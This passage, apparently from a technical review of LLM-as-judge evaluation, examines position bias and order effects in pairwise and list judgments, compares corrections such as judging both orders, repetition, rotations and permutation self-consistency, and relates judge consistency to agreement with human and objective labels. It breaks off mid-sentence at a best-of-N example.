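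The researchers also ran regressions to see what predicts order effects, and compared them by AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra variables and is lower for better models. When they predicted consistency on MT-bench, leaving out the quality gap raised AIC by 753, about as much as leaving out the judge's identity (718). Leaving out the length of the answers raised it by only 1. When they predicted which slot the judge favored, leaving out the quality gap raised AIC by 48, compared with 1,237 for the judge's identity. A small gap therefore helps predict that a verdict will flip, but helps little in predicting which slot will benefit.

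Brocai and Becker avoid the circularity by using human ratings to measure the gap. Six small judges compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. For readability, the table compares the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and the quarter with the largest. For essays, it compares pairs with the same human score and pairs at least two points apart on a six-point scale. The figures are flip rates:

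| Judge | Readability, close | Readability, far | Essays, close | Essays, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% | 38% | 16% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 30% | 8% | 35% | 6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 27% | 3% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91% | 54% | 81% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 4% | 22% | 5% |

Every judge flipped more often on close pairs than on far ones. Chance can't explain any of the flips by the four Ministral and Gemma judges, because the researchers ran them so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. A judge with a strong slot preference can still flip often when the gap is wide, as Gemma 3 4B did on about half of the far pairs.

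Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the difference in strength between the two candidates, which is near zero for a close pair. Gemma 3 4B flipped on 78% of all readability pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 22%, but once both orders were combined, their rankings correlated about equally well with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69).

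This is reassuring for someone who ranks many texts of varied quality and runs both orders, but less so for someone who compares two leading systems, since most of their pairs will be close in quality.

### An unsure judge does not mean equal candidates

A flipped verdict does little harm when the two answers are close in quality, but a judge can rate answers as close when they aren't. This can happen when one answer is right and the other contains an error that the judge can't detect. The order of the answers may then determine whether the judge picks the correct one.

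Jev's results suggest that this happens. In single judgments, its verdict had a probability of at least 0.9 on 77% of RewardBench pairs but only 39% of JudgeBench pairs, although every JudgeBench pair has an objectively better answer. Li and colleagues also found that on the 214 items where Jev was least certain, with a probability below 0.6, Jev was right 55% of the time and GPT-6 70%. Some of these items were single answers, not pairs, but the comparison shows a stronger judge could often find a difference that Jev missed.

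Order is therefore most harmful when the candidates differ in a way that matters and the judge can't tell which is better. These cases can't always be identified from human ratings of how close two answers are, or from the answers' style or length.

Which pairs are close calls also depends partly on the judge. In the position test by Lukassen and colleagues, when one typed model flipped on a pair, another flipped on it 32% of the time, compared with 14% of the time when the first had not. For two LLM judges from 2026, the figures were 14% and 9%. Pairs that are difficult for one judge may therefore be a poor test of order effects in another.

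### Why do some judges favor the first slot and others the last?

Nobody has a good explanation for the direction of the preference, which can reverse between tasks even for the same judge. In the study by Brocai and Becker, the share of flips that favored the first slot was:

| Judge | Readability | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 89% | 2% |
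| Ministral 3 14B | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 86% |

Four of the six judges switched from mostly favoring the first slot in one task to mostly favoring the second in the other. Their architecture was the same in both tasks, so it can't explain the switch by itself.

Additional training can change the direction of the order effect too. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both built on Qwen3.8-27B. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, moving a response to the second slot lowered its share of Qwen's verdicts by 6 to 8 points, raised its share of Clef's by 7 to 9, and made no difference to its share of Perplexity Decider's. Prompt layout can also matter. Moving a response to the second slot lowered the probability that Solar Decide gave it by 0.12 on average when the material was in one block, but the average change was close to zero when the question and each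 response had separate fields.

The readability and essay tasks used different texts and questions, and the essay prompt also included a long source article and a list of criteria. Changing one of these at a time would narrow down the cause. For example, an experimenter could keep the essays and the question but remove the article, or keep the school texts and ask which is harder instead of easier. Until someone runs such tests, a slot preference measured on one task is a poor guide to the same judge's preference on another.

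## Which corrections for order effects work, and what do they cost?

Judging every pair in both orders removes the average advantage of either position but doubles the number of calls. Individual verdicts can still be unreliable. When the two orders produce different winners, the pair remains undecided, and settling it requires token probabilities, more calls or a human opinion. When the judge ranks a whole list, about five shuffles give most of the benefit of twenty. Reordering the candidates doesn't correct a preference for long or well-formatted answers.

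The correction that requires the fewest judge calls is to pick a random order for each pair and ask once. This balances the slots over many questions, but order can still affect any single verdict. If a judge always chooses the first slot, random ordering gives each system about half the wins, and asking about each pair in both orders makes every pair a tie. In both cases, neither system gains from its position, but the verdicts contain no information about quality.

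| Correction | Calls per pair | Calls for a list of seven |
|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | 1 |
| Both orders, or every rotation of a list | 2 | 7 |
| Both orders, repeated until one candidate leads | 3 to 9 on average | not tested |
| Several shuffles combined into one ranking | not applicable | 5 to 20 |

Judging each pair a second time with the candidates swapped doubles the cost but hardly lengthens the wait, because the two calls can run at the same time. In the October 2026 tests by Lukassen and colleagues, 1,000 pairwise judgments in a single order cost between $0.31 (Claude Haiku 5.5) and $7.28 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) with the five LLM judges from 2026, and between $0.02 and $0.20 with the typed decision models.

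### Judging a pair in both orders

Most researchers who use both orders apply the tie rule from the 2023 MT-bench paper: a candidate wins only if the judge prefers it both times. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, uses it with GPT-5.1 as the judge. If the judge's probabilities are available, a program can instead average each candidate's probability over the two orders. The table compares the two methods on three invented pairs:

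| Pair | Probability that A wins, A first | Probability that A wins, A second | Tie rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% | Tie | 67.5%, so A wins |
| 2 | 60% | 5% | Tie | 32.5%, so B wins |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | Tie | 50%, a tie |

The judge always picks the more probable answer, so it changes its choice on all three pairs when the order is swapped. In pair 1, it is almost certain of A in one order and leans only slightly toward B in the other. The tie rule discards that difference in strength. A disagreement shows only that the judge's slot preference is stronger than its preference between the candidates, while the average also shows which candidate it prefers.

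A program can also average the log-odds. For pair 1 they are 2.94 and −0.41, and their mean of 1.27 corresponds to 78% for A. Both averages always pick the same winner, because each favors A exactly when A's probability in one order exceeds B's probability in the other. But Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that if the slot adds a constant to the log-odds, averaging the log-odds cancels it exactly, while averaging the probabilities pulls the result toward 50%. Averaging the log-odds is therefore the better way to measure how strongly the judge prefers a candidate.

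Lukassen and colleagues called each of their eight typed decision models twice, once with each candidate order, and averaged the probabilities. This removes position bias by construction, since each response appears once in each slot. Accuracy changed by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points, so the second call mostly improved consistency.

When a judge returns only text, the tie rule is harmless for comparing two systems if each tie counts as half a win for both, because the totals are the same as if every verdict in both orders counted separately. The rule is a problem when someone needs a winner for each pair.

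### How the tie rule changes measured accuracy

Soumik (2026), in a second paper called *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies on five judges from 2024 and 2025. They included a plain prompt, the tie rule, a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and several kinds of voting. The table shows how often the plain prompt and the tie rule matched the human label, on 400 MT-bench pairs and about 200 pairs from LLMBar, the set designed to mislead judges:

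| Judge | MT-bench, one order | MT-bench, tie rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The tie rule raised agreement slightly on MT-bench and lowered it on LLMBar. The MT-bench gain was significant only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Soumik concludes that swapping harms judging on pairs with a clearly better answer. Much of this result comes from the scoring, which counts a tie as correct only if the human label is also a tie. Human labels are ties for 24% of the MT-bench pairs and none of the LLMBar pairs.

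When no label is a tie, a single call is right on average for half of the pairs where swapping the order flips the judge's verdict. The tie rule calls all of these pairs ties, so it gets none right. The loss in accuracy is therefore half the flip rate, and GPT-4o's loss of 11 points would correspond to a flip rate of about 22%. Breaking each tie with a coin toss would restore the expected accuracy of a single call, so the drop on LLMBar comes from declaring ties and is not a sign that the second order made the judge worse.

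Even on MT-bench, the rule spoiled some correct verdicts. For GPT-4o, it corrected 39 and spoiled 30.

Soumik also tried both orders with a longer prompt that asks for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning. On MT-bench, this raised agreement to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69.5% for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama, but made almost no difference for the other two judges. With Claude, 12% of pairs ended in a tie, either declared by the model or assigned to it, down from 33% with the plain prompt in both orders, so a better prompt can settle many pairs without extra calls. The two calls together cost about $0.001 per pair with Flash and $0.015 with Claude. On LLMBar, using both orders with the longer prompt lowered Llama's agreement to 53.5%. Step-by-step reasoning in a single call did better there, raising Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%.

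The paper also reports that position bias is negligible in all five judges, at no more than 0.04. This figure is the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second, on 50 pairs of identical answers with ties allowed. Because a judge can simply declare identical answers a tie, the test reveals little about how order affects its verdicts on different answers of similar quality. The measure can also hide bias if a judge prefers the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, since these preferences cancel out.

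Order or chance still affected the verdicts on MT-bench. GPT-4o declared 14 ties in one order, but there were 83 after conflicting verdicts were also counted as ties, so the two orders gave conflicting verdicts for at least 69 pairs. The same calculation puts the minimum share of conflicting pairs between 8% and 17%, depending on which of the five judges was used. Some of these conflicts are random because Soumik ran the judges at temperature 0.1, but the random share is unknown because Soumik didn't report how often verdicts changed when the same prompt was repeated.

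### Repeating both orders until one candidate leads

More calls can settle a disagreement between the two orders if the judge's answers vary between repeats. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) tested this at Spotify in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, using three unnamed models to compare search passages and chatbot answers at temperature 0.1. The method with the most calls used 12 in each order and took the majority of the 24 verdicts.

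Their cheaper method starts with one call in each order. If the two verdicts agree, it stops. Otherwise it repeats the pair of calls until one candidate has more votes in total, and declares a tie if neither does after 24 calls. For example, suppose A wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second in each of the first two rounds, then wins in both orders in the third. A now leads by four votes to two, so the method stops after six calls.

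This works because on 94% to 99% of pairs, depending on the model and data set, at least one order gave the same verdict in all 12 repeats. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that the verdict is stable when the slot preference and the judge's view of the candidates favor the same candidate, and varies when they conflict. So if A always wins in one order and only sometimes wins in the other, A is probably the judge's real preference.

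| Method | Average calls per pair, search passages | Average calls per pair, chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Once in each order | 2 | 2 |
| Stop when one candidate leads | 3.1 to 4.8 | 3.3 to 9.4 |
| The same, with a limit based on stated confidence | 2.4 to 2.9 | 2.6 to 4.7 |
| All 24 calls | 24 | 24 |

Stopping early was as accurate as making all 24 calls and used 81% fewer calls on average. Asking once in each order was clearly less accurate. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which could not be correct because every pair had a preferred answer.

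The version with a confidence limit used 87% fewer calls, with slightly lower accuracy. It asks the judge how confident it is and uses the reply to predict how many repeats are worthwhile. To fit that prediction, the researchers made all 24 calls on a tenth of the pairs. They state that their averages include these calls, but that can't be right. With 24 calls on a tenth of the pairs and at least two on the rest, the average would be at least 4.2, which is more than they report. For a new task, this version may therefore save few or no calls compared with plain early stopping, unless the prediction fitted on an earlier task carries over.

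Repetition can't help if the judge always picks the same slot on a pair. The procedure then uses all 24 calls and ends in a tie. The model that needed 9.4 calls on chatbot answers favored the first slot on more than half the pairs in three of the four data sets.

On one of these data sets, another model chose the same answer in all 24 calls for 37% of pairs, favored the first slot for 30% and favored the last for 33%. Because the two slot preferences nearly cancel out, correcting for the average slot advantage would change almost nothing, even though the verdicts on most pairs varied with order or chance.

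### Rotations and random shuffles for lists

A list of seven candidates has 5,040 possible orders, but rotating the list puts each candidate in every slot once with only seven orders. Each rotation moves the first candidate to the end.

Suppose a judge would score A at 5, B at 4.5 and C at 3, but adds one point to whichever comes first:

| Order | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | A |
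| B, C, A | 5 | 5.5 | 3 | B |
| C, A, B | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | A |

A wins two of the three votes. Every candidate received the extra point once, so the gaps between their average scores are also correct. If the first slot added 2.5 points instead, each candidate would win when it came first and the votes would split evenly, but the average scores would still put A ahead. As with pairs, the votes lose information that scores or probabilities keep.

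Rotations put each candidate in every position equally often, but they don't balance which candidate comes before which. A precedes B in two of the three orders above, and with seven candidates, A would precede its neighbor B in six of the seven. This matters if the judge treats an earlier answer as the standard for later ones. Adding the reverse of each rotation corrects the imbalance but brings the total to 14 calls for seven candidates.

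Random shuffles balance both properties only on average. In seven random shuffles of seven candidates, a given candidate has a 34% chance of never coming first. This imbalance hardly matters over a thousand questions, but rotations are safer for choosing the best answer to a single question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that random orders worked about as well as rotations and their reverses, though they reordered the score options in a rubric, not the candidates.

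### Permutation self-consistency

Several shuffles of one list produce several rankings, and a program has to combine them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, proposed permutation self-consistency, which chooses the ranking that is closest to all of them together. Distance here is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, written $d$. If the judge's rankings are $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$, the result is

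$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{k=1}^{m} d(\sigma_k, \sigma).$$

For example, five shuffles of three candidates might produce the rankings ABC, ABC, BCA, BAC and CBA. A and B each come first twice, so counting first places gives a tie. The program instead checks all six possible rankings:

| Possible result | ABC | ABC | BCA | BAC | CBA | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
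| ABC | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| BCA | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ACB | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| CBA | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| CAB | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The ranking BAC has the smallest total. B comes first because three of the five rankings place it above A, a preference that counting only first places ignores. A computer can check all 5,040 possible rankings of seven candidates. An exact search can be too slow for long lists, but good approximations exist.

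Tang and colleagues had models rank the same items in 20 shuffled orders, then combined the rankings. When GPT-4 sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, Kendall's tau with the correct order rose from 0.835 for a typical single run to 0.896. For GPT-3.5 it rose from 0.640 to 0.752. The combined ranking also beat the best of the 20 single runs. In document search, GPT-4's nDCG@10 rose from 60.9 to 64.9 with 20 passages in one prompt, but only from 75.0 to 75.7 with sliding windows over 100 passages. The method slightly lowered RankVicuna's scores in two tests. RankVicuna had already been trained on shuffled lists, so it had less order bias to remove.

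Five shuffles gave 67% of the improvement that 20 did. Shuffling was essential, because raising the temperature had little effect on quality. The method of combining the rankings mattered less. A simpler formula that sums $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ for each candidate over all runs achieved 93.5% of the improvement.

The researchers also prove that the result converges to the true ranking as the number of shuffles grows, if the judge always gets at least some pairs right and its other placements are random. That condition fails when the judge favors a candidate for a reason that shuffling doesn't remove, such as length. The experiments used models from 2023 and didn't involve judging answers, so the size of the gain for a current judge is unknown.

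### Estimating the order effect

Another approach estimates the first slot's advantage and subtracts it. This adds one term, $b$, to the Bradley-Terry model, as Zhang and colleagues do. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the candidates' strengths, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are $z_i - z_j + b$ when $i$ comes first and $z_i - z_j - b$ when $j$ does.

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time when A comes first, a log-odds of 1.10, and 60% of the time when A comes second, a log-odds of 0.41. Averaging the two log-odds gives a quality difference of 0.75, and half the gap between them gives the advantage of coming first, $b = 0.35$, which can't be separated from quality using only one order.

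With two candidates, the judge therefore has to see both orders to separate position bias from quality. With three or more, Cai and colleagues prove that a cycle of comparisons can be enough. If the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, the three quality differences add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to $3b$, where $b$ is the position bias. This relies on the quality differences adding up exactly as the model assumes, so showing each pair in both orders is safer.

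A common design fails this test because it compares every system with one fixed baseline and always puts the baseline second, which produces no cycles or swapped pairs. The systems all get the same advantage, so their ranking is unaffected, but the results don't show whether any of them really beats the baseline.

Estimating $b$ can take far fewer swapped comparisons than judging every pair in both orders. Cai and colleagues tested five order-sensitive judges on three sets of human preferences, with only 5% of the comparisons in the swapped order. Rankings from a model with an order term stayed accurate, while rankings from a model without one became much worse.

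The estimate doesn't carry over to other material. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, fitted the same kind of term to comparisons of factual answers. Three of their judges also appear in the study of news summaries by Zhang and colleagues. The table shows $b$ on the same scale for both:

| Judge | Factual answers | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.08 | −0.22 |
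| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | −1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | −4.70 |

The first two judges behave similarly in both studies, but Haiku 4.5 shows no preference for either slot on factual answers and an overwhelming preference for the second slot on summaries. This is another reason to check the raw replies in the summary experiment. If the result is real, a correction estimated on factual answers would not correct Haiku's verdicts on summaries.

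The model uses one value of $b$ for all pairs, so it can correct a ranking of systems for the average slot advantage but can't correct individual verdicts.

### Biases that reordering leaves in place

Judging each pair in both orders does not remove a judge's preference for length or formatting, because an answer keeps both when its position changes. Soumik showed five judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings and lists, in both orders. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. The choice of tie rule changed these figures by at most 0.06.

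Part of this preference for markdown may be reasonable, because markdown can make technical answers easier to read. The preference was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. But one of the two people was Soumik, and the two agreed on only 53% of pairs.

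The natural next step is to add a term for length or style to the Bradley-Terry model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't estimate it. Let $x_i$ be 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and let $c$ be the judge's preference for elaboration. Each comparison then depends on

$$(z_i + c\,x_i) - (z_j + c\,x_j) \pm b.$$

The verdicts can't show whether elaborate answers are better or the judge merely likes elaboration, because adding 1 to the strength of every elaborate answer and subtracting 1 from the elaboration term $c$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Even 26 times as many comparisons provided no evidence of how much each explanation contributed. The order term doesn't have this problem because the same answer can appear in both slots.

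They also had each judge find the five best of 30 answers, in which elaboration was unrelated to quality. Taking a majority vote over both orders found 61% of the five, the same as counting wins without the vote. Removing the part of the score associated with length raised this to 85%. But the same kind of correction does harm when people prefer longer texts. On SummEval, it lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

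One solution is to show the judge the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, so that differences in quality cancel out. Another is to collect some trusted labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. In the tests, this check never wrongly approved the correction when it used ten or more labels, but with 40 labels it approved only 59% of the corrections that would have helped. Getting 40 labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14 per set of 30 answers, ten times as much as the cheap judge's verdicts.

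### Adding human labels

Human votes are also the only direct way to learn whether a judge's ranking, once free of order effects, matches what people want. The method in *DIAL* combines many LLM verdicts with a few human votes in three steps:

1. It fits a Bradley-Terry model with an order term to each judge.
2. It extracts the ranking pattern that the judges share.
3. It uses the human votes to estimate how closely people follow that pattern, and relies less on the judges if they predict the votes poorly.

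The saving comes from having fewer unknowns. Ranking $N$ systems from human votes alone means estimating $N - 1$ differences in strength. If people follow the judges' shared pattern, only one number remains, namely how strongly they follow it. With $n$ human votes, the expected error, measured as extra prediction loss, is roughly

$$\frac{N-1}{2n} \text{ from votes alone, and } \Delta + \frac{1}{2n} \text{ with the judges' pattern,}$$

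where $\Delta$ is the mismatch between people and that pattern. For 20 systems and 100 votes, the judges help if $\Delta$ is below about 0.09. With 1,000 votes, it has to be below 0.009. More votes reduce the random error but not the mismatch, so the best weight for the judges falls as votes accumulate.

Cai and colleagues tested the combined method with more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, the ordinary model needed at least 800 human votes to give usable estimates in every trial. The combined method agreed well with the human ranking with fewer votes. With 800 or more votes, an existing method called AtC was about as good, with a Kendall's tau within 0.013 of the combined method's.

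### Why adding judges often helps little

A panel of judges can vote on each pair, which takes one call per judge for each candidate order. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. In practice, judges tend to fail on the same questions, so the gain is usually smaller.

Yang and colleagues measure this with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are always right or wrong together. They model a judge's chance of being right, $q$, as varying from question to question around its average accuracy $p$:

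$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

For judges with 80% accuracy, the model predicts:

| Correlation of errors | Accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 89.6% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 85.1% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 80.5% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 80.0% |

On LLMBar, repeated votes by the same model at temperature 0.7 were correlated at 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges. A panel of three or five such votes is therefore little more accurate than a single vote. A formula that assumes independent votes mispredicted the panels' accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for one that accounts for the correlation.

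The paper's main example is Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This judge is a poor illustration because it is wrong more often than right, so a majority of independent votes would have been even less accurate. The small prediction error across all the panels is better evidence.

Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar overlap between typed decision models and LLM judges, which tended to change their verdicts on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 across all the bias tests. *CARE* (2026) warns that biases can also compound when many judges vote, even if each judge is corrected separately.

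If every judge on a panel sees the candidates in the same order, voting doesn't remove a preference they share for one slot. Showing half the judges the swapped order requires no extra calls, but it cancels the preference only if both halves favor the slot about equally. Showing each judge both orders is safer if the budget allows twice as many calls.

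## Does a consistent judge choose the better output?

A consistent judge can still be wrong, because it can give the same wrong verdict every time. The strongest judges of late 2026 pick the right answer on about 95% of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. On open-ended questions, good judges match people's choices 80–85% of the time, which is close to the limit set by disagreement among people. Choosing the best of several similar answers is harder, and the result depends heavily on how the judge reports its verdict.

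### Stable but wrong

A judge that always preferred the longer of two responses would be perfectly consistent. Its choice would stay the same if the responses swapped positions, the prompt were reworded or the same prompt were sent again. But *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the benchmark's preferred response is the longer one in only 40.3% of RewardBench pairs, so this judge would do worse than a coin toss. An equally consistent judge that always preferred the shorter response would be right 59.7% of the time.

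Chen and colleagues also trained a simple predictor that uses only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. It reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would get 50%. Agreement at this level is therefore weak evidence that a judge evaluates the content, although people may have good reasons to prefer longer or better formatted answers.

The same researchers tested whether judges respond to changes that should matter. They edited scientific claims either by changing only the format, tone or word order, or by making the claim go beyond its evidence, for example by deleting "may" or extending a local result to all regions. Three people checked which edits changed what the sentence claimed. On average, seven mostly small or cheap judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the important ones. The low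 sensitivity is the more informative result, because the researchers set each judge's threshold so that at least 90% of verdicts survived the harmless edits, which partly explains the high stability. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the important changes.

Consistency across repeats of the same prompt reveals even less about accuracy. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine people's scores. The people agreed almost perfectly with each other, so noisy human ratings can't explain the low correlations.

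Strong judges also make mistakes that persist when the answers are swapped. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 with reasoning on 350 JudgeBench pairs. The model was wrong on 6.9% of them, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on only 1.4%. It must therefore have chosen the wrong answer in both orders on at least 5.5% of pairs, about four fifths of its errors, and judging in both orders can't reveal these mistakes.

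### Agreement with human and objective labels

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with the labels of three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, JudgeBench which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench which of two responses its makers marked as preferred. The table shows seven of the judges, with each judge's rank by kappa in brackets:

| Judge | MT-Bench, raw | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, raw | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, raw | RewardBench, kappa |
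|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 96.4% | 0.841 (2) | 95.6% | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 95.6% | 0.875 (1) | 94.3% | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 (3) | 79.1% | 0.545 (13) | 92.1% | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 66.4% | 0.283 (20) | 89.2% | 0.769 (17) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 0.435 (15) | 83.1% | 0.653 (7) | 93.7% | 0.873 (6) |
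| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 86.8% | 0.715 (5) | 92.0% | 0.834 (10) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 (21) | 69.6% | 0.372 (16) | 90.1% | 0.798 (15) |

On MT-Bench, kappa is 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones, because it includes agreement by chance.

### How much of the gap comes from ties?

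Chance explains less than half of the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third because there are three labels (A, B and tie). With that value, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, not 0.511.

The mismatch arises because raw agreement leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. On the pairs without ties, chance agreement is about one half, so the kappa for those pairs alone would be

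$$\frac{0.849 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.70.$$

The correction for chance therefore accounts for about 15 of the 34 points. The other 19 probably come from the tied pairs.

A simple example shows this is plausible. In Subramanian's sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs, people called 22% ties. Suppose Gemini matches people on 84.9% of the other pairs but calls a tie on only one in six of the pairs that people tied. Overall agreement is then 70%, chance agreement is 38%, and kappa is 0.51, the reported value. Judges that rarely call ties will have a low kappa on MT-Bench even if they are good at picking winners. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, also warns that differences in the use of ties affect both raw agreement and kappa.

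A kappa of 0.5 also looks better when compared with the agreement between human raters. In the original MT-Bench study, two human raters agreed on 63% of pairs when ties were included. If ties were as common as in the example, that is a kappa of about 0.43. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore agree with a human rater about as well as another human would, although the two studies may not have used the same pairs.

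Kappa can also be low because one label is very common. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, three judges decided whether answers met particular requirements. Each pair of judges agreed on 93–95% of items, but because about 90% of items passed, they would have agreed on about 85% by chance, so their kappas were only 0.53 to 0.64. The judges still ranked the 14 tested models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97.

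### Why judges change rank between benchmarks

Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 ranks seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on all three benchmarks.

Part of the movement in rank comes from how close the judges are on MT-Bench. Their kappas range from 0.376 to 0.511, with an average gap of less than 0.01 between neighboring ranks. With 2,391 comparisons, the standard error of each kappa is about 0.015, so many of the ranks are uncertain. On JudgeBench the range is much wider, from 0.271 to 0.875. That benchmark has only 350 pairs, so the order of the five lowest judges means little, but the gap between them and the best judges is far too large to be due to chance.

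The benchmarks also test different abilities. A judge can often use clarity, detail and tone to predict which of two answers people will prefer. On JudgeBench, it usually has to work out whether a solution to a mathematics, coding or reasoning problem is right. Llama 3.3 70B is nearly as good as any judge at predicting preferences, but it is right on only 66% of JudgeBench pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

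Reasoning before the verdict helps most with the second task. Norman and colleagues limited this reasoning, so their figures may understate what some models can do. In Subramanian's tests, the small model Qwen3.5-4B got 65.6% of JudgeBench pairs right without reasoning and 84.0% with it. The 84.0% figure comes from showing the answers in only one order, but the 18-point difference is too large for that to explain.

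### High repeatability alongside position bias

Norman and colleagues predicted that at least one judge would be both highly repeatable and clearly biased toward one position. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for more than two runs and equals 1 when all runs agree. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash fit the prediction. Their alphas on MT-Bench, 0.992 and 0.988, were the highest of the 17 judges tested, and they also had the two largest position biases.

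A judge can be consistent but inaccurate, because a judge that always picks the same slot when it is unsure gives the same verdict on every repeat. Qwen 3 8B was also highly repeatable on JudgeBench, with an alpha of 0.979, but was right on only 64.5% of pairs.

Across the 17 judges, the correlation between repeatability and kappa on JudgeBench is only about 0.3, and with so few judges the true correlation could easily be zero. The flip rate is a much better guide because it correlates strongly with accuracy. A researcher who can make only one extra call per pair is therefore better off swapping the candidates than repeating the prompt.

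### Choosing the best of several answers

A judge can agree well with reference scores overall and still be poor at choosing among answers to one question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg used four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions. The answers came from two Llama models and were similar in quality. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and a program picked the highest-scoring answer to each question, breaking ties at random.

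The study measures success as recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}{\text{quality of best choice} - \text{quality of random choice}}.$$

Each term is an average over all questions. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many people would consider acceptable.

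The paper's example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 shows what goes wrong. If the judge gives all four the same score, the program picks one at random, and the expected quality is 0.74. The table adds three other possible verdicts:

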